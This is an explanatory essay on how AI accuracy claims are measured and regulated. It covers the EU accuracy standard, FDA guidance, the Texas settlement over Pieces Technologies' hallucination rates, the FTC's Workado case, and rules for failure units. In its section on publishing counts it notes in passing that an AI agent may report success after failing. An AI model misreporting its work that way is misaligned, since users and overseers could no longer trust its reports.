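Work on the accuracy standard is at an early stage. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected Part 2 of a series on trustworthy AI to be a joint standard on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Part 2 was about transparency, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed no general accuracy standard. Work on a separate Part 4, on accuracy, began on 4 August, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports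 that in October the Commission announced the official listing of a standard for high-risk AI, but that this standard covers quality management.

The finished standard probably won't prescribe a unit. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is "not specific to any particular sector", so it has to work for exam marking as well as for medical scanners. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and document metrics but leave the hard choices to providers. They note that European standards bodies usually avoid moral questions and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The narrower standards in progress for computer vision and language systems could more easily prescribe a unit, such as the image or the document, but the researchers doubt that these standards will specify which errors matter most.

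### American guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 for makers of medical devices that use AI. It recommends telling users what the AI does, how well it performed in testing and what its known limitations are. Suitable performance measures include sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the device correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears.

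Like the EU, the FDA left the choice of measure to the maker. The document was a draft for public comment, and even final FDA guidance is not legally binding. But makers have to satisfy the agency before they can sell many of these devices, so they have a strong reason to follow its recommendations.

### One error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' condition and treatment for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company. According to his office's press release, investigators found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company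 patient data to produce the summaries.

The advertised phrase gives no unit for the 100,000, which were probably summaries. In an earlier press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its system had written more than a million summaries, and its chief executive hoped for less than one severe error per million summaries.

That press release also shows how easily readers can misread small rates. Its opening lines give a hallucination rate of "<.001", and the main text gives a *severe* hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%". Both equal 1 in 1,000, but the first would include minor errors and the second would not. The later advertisements also claimed a rate of "<.001%", which is 1 in 100,000. The system may have improved that much in the meantime, but a reader who overlooked the percent sign would be wrong by a factor of 100.

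The 2023 error rate looks much higher when counted by patient instead of by summary. The company had written about 14 summaries for each of its 72,000 patients. If just under 1 summary in 1,000 contained a severe error, nearly 1,000 summaries did. If each of these concerned a different patient, about 1 patient in 72 had a summary with a severe error. At the later rate of 1 summary in 100,000, about 1 patient in 7,200 would have one.

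The company contrasted its 0.1% with studies in which up to 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. The company's figure counts summaries, while the studies counted whole records, which can build up over years. If the AI's errors are also counted per patient, at 14 summaries each, its apparent 100-fold advantage falls to about sevenfold. Even that comparison favors the AI, because a medical record usually contains much more than 14 summaries.

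Accounts of the case differ on what the company claimed. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes a single "severe" rate written in two ways. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* describes a "critical" rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000. A hospital choosing a system would need to know whether critical errors were a separate category and which errors it included.

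The settlement sets rules for the company's marketing for five years. If the company cites a metric or benchmark for its AI's output, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculates the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The company must also tell customers about known limitations, the kinds of data or models used in training, and misuses that make errors more likely. The attorney general added that hospital staff should understand how far to rely on the product, which is close to a definition of calibrated reliance.

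The company paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations by severity. The attorney general's announcement doesn't give a corrected rate. The company signed a voluntary assurance, so no court decided whether the advertised rate was true.

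The settlement doesn't prescribe a unit, but the duty to explain would let a hospital convert the company's figure to a different one. If the company defined its figure as severe errors per summary, a hospital could estimate the rate per patient from the number of summaries it used per patient. The auditor option is less helpful here because an auditor can confirm that a figure is right without telling the hospital what was counted.

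A later federal case concerned the reference class, here the kind of text being checked. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the tool had been developed for academic writing and that independent tests on general text found it right only 53% of the time. Both figures give the share of texts classified correctly, so a rule prescribing that unit would not have changed Workado's claim.

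### Four possible rules

Lawmakers who wanted to go further than the EU or Texas could write the rule in several ways. The table shows what each version would require of the office assistant's developer if ten million users each gave the assistant 2,500 tasks a year.

| Rule | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| No prescribed unit, but a duty to explain the chosen one | 1 error in 20,000 decisions, with a definition of a decision |
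| One unit for each type of product | 1 failure in 1,000 tasks |
| Two units together | 1 failure in 1,000 tasks, or 2.5 in a typical year |
| Failure counts and exposure | 25 million failures in 25 billion tasks and 2.5 billion hours of running time |

The EU and Texas chose versions of the first rule. The other three have precedents outside office software. Aviation regulators set limits per flight hour, American fuel labels show miles per gallon beside gallons per 100 miles, and California collects both the miles that self-driving cars travel and counts of particular events.

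### The case for one unit per product

Suppose a rival assistant fails in 1 of every 2,000 tasks, half as often as the invented one. Its developer advertises that figure, while the invented assistant's developer advertises 1 error in 20,000 decisions, so the better product appears ten times worse. A duty to explain would help a careful buyer who read that each task contains 20 decisions and did the division, but most buyers would probably compare the two headline figures. If both developers had to report failures per task, buyers could see which assistant was better without calculating.

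A common unit also means developers no longer gain by choosing a flattering one. Without it, a developer that reports failures per task loses customers to one that reports the failure rate per decision, which looks lower, so even a company that would prefer to publish the per-task figure has a reason not to.

The unit should also be one that customers can count. The AI Act requires deployers to monitor the high-risk systems they use. A firm can count the invoices its assistant paid wrongly, but it may have no record of how many decisions the assistant made while processing them. If the declared rate is per task, the firm can compare it with its own results and complain when they are much worse.

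Supporters of a fixed unit could add that it makes claims easier to enforce, since a regulator could test every product in the same way. The Texas case gives this argument limited support. The company said the case was about how it reported hallucination rates under its own severity classification, and requiring everyone to report errors per summary would not have settled which errors were severe. To enforce an accuracy claim, a regulator needs a clear definition of failure. If a company publishes its own definition, the regulator can test the claim against it, even if competitors use different definitions.

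### The case against

The number of failures per task depends on which tasks are tested. The invented assistant does much worse on payments to new suppliers. If these make up 40% of the test, it fails on about 1 task in 120, and if the test includes none, it fails on 1 in 5,000. The choice of test tasks can therefore change the published rate about 40-fold, while switching the unit from tasks to decisions changes it only 20-fold. If a regulator prescribed the unit but not the mix of tasks, developers could still make their products look more reliable by testing them on easier tasks.

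Developers could also lower their reported failure rate by redefining a task. If the assistant's developer counted "pay this invoice and file the receipt" as two tasks, it could halve that rate for the same work. Adding thousands of easy calendar reminders to the total would also lower the rate. California's disengagement reports created a similar incentive, because companies could improve their rate by testing on easier roads.

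A regulator could respond by fixing a standard set of tasks, as governments do when they test cars for fuel economy, but developers would then have a reason to tune their products to those tasks. A standard set would also suit a narrow product, such as software that reads mammograms, much better than a general assistant that both pays invoices and writes code. For general assistants, "type of product" may not be a workable category.

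Rules also change more slowly than AI does. The American government took years to change its fuel label after admitting that miles per gallon could mislead. Work on the European accuracy standard began 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. If the length of tasks that AI agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 20-fold in that time. A failure rate per task could then describe half-hour tasks when a committee starts drafting and ten-hour tasks when companies have to comply.

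The choice of unit influences which products look good, so it matters who sits on the committee that makes it. Luxembourg's standards body invites companies in the market to help draft AI standards. These companies know the technology, but they also have products to sell. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the drafting of EU AI standards more transparent. Transparency would matter more if a standard prescribed how companies must advertise their products' reliability.

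Finally, people may ignore the result, as American car shoppers seem to have done with personal estimates of fuel costs. This objection is stronger for consumers than for organisations. According to WilmerHale's summary of the Texas allegations, the company's accuracy claims led the four hospitals to share their patients' data. If so, professional buyers respond to reliability figures, and misleading ones can do damage.

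### Two figures on one label

Publishing both a failure rate per task and the number of failures per year would avoid some of these problems. The per-task rate would let each buyer adjust for their own use, and the yearly number would show how the failures add up. Someone who thought of 1 in 1,000 as practically never would learn that it means two or three failures a year.

The regulator would have to define a typical year, as the American fuel label does by assuming 15,000 miles of driving. Otherwise, the developer could assume a user gives the assistant one task a day and advertise one failure every four years. Any fixed assumption will be wrong for many people, so the label should state the assumed number of tasks beside the result.

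The yearly figure should be the expected number of failures. When failures are common, the chance of at least one in a year is too similar across products to help users compare them. For a rare, severe failure, such as destroying the only copy of a firm's accounts, either measure would do because the two are almost equal.

Showing two figures can also mislead people. AI buyers might treat a per-task rate and a yearly number as two separate reasons to avoid a product, much as some car buyers seem to count fuel efficiency twice when they see two measures of it. The yearly number might also lead the user of the invented assistant to check every task, which would take more time than the assistant saved. Nobody has tested such a label on people who use AI, so a regulator that wanted one should first run an experiment that counts how many right and wrong outputs people accept.

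### Publishing the counts

A rule that required developers to publish failure counts and exposure would let readers choose the unit. From the invented developer's figures, a buyer could calculate failures per task and a safety researcher could calculate failures per hour. If the developer also published how many users had experienced at least one failure, readers could see whether a few people had most of the failures. Few ordinary users would do these calculations, but journalists, insurers and consumer groups could do them and publish the results.

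Most developers can easily collect the exposure figures, because their systems record how much people use them. Failures are much harder to count, because a user may never notice a payment to the wrong account, and an agent may report success after failing. If users noticed and reported only 1 in 10 of the invented assistant's failures, its published rate would be 1 in 10,000 tasks. A rival that failed half as often but found all its failures would publish a rate of 1 in 2,000 and look five times worse. The rule would therefore reward companies for making complaints difficult.

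Regulators could avoid this by requiring developers to have a random sample of tasks checked. Estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10% means checking roughly 100,000 tasks. At two minutes each, that would take about 3,300 hours, or two people working for a year. A company with ten million users could easily afford this, but a start-up with a few hundred customers could not. Regulators could let small companies check fewer tasks and publish an upper limit on the rate instead of an estimate.

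Checking a sample also means showing reviewers customers' invoices and messages, so the rule would need privacy protections. The reviewers would still need to agree on what counts as a failure. According to Portail Qualité, an international standard is being developed for the data to include in AI incident reports. It could help companies describe failures in the same way, but calculating a rate would still require exposure figures alongside the reports.

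Total counts make alarming headlines and can make a less reliable product look better. "AI assistant makes 25 million mistakes a year" would be true of the invented product, while a rival with a tenth of the users and twice the failure rate could say it made only 5 million. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring companies to publish the number of tasks wherever they publish the number of failures, and to break both down by type of task. For the invented assistant, that breakdown would reveal the failures on payments to new suppliers, which the other three rules might not.
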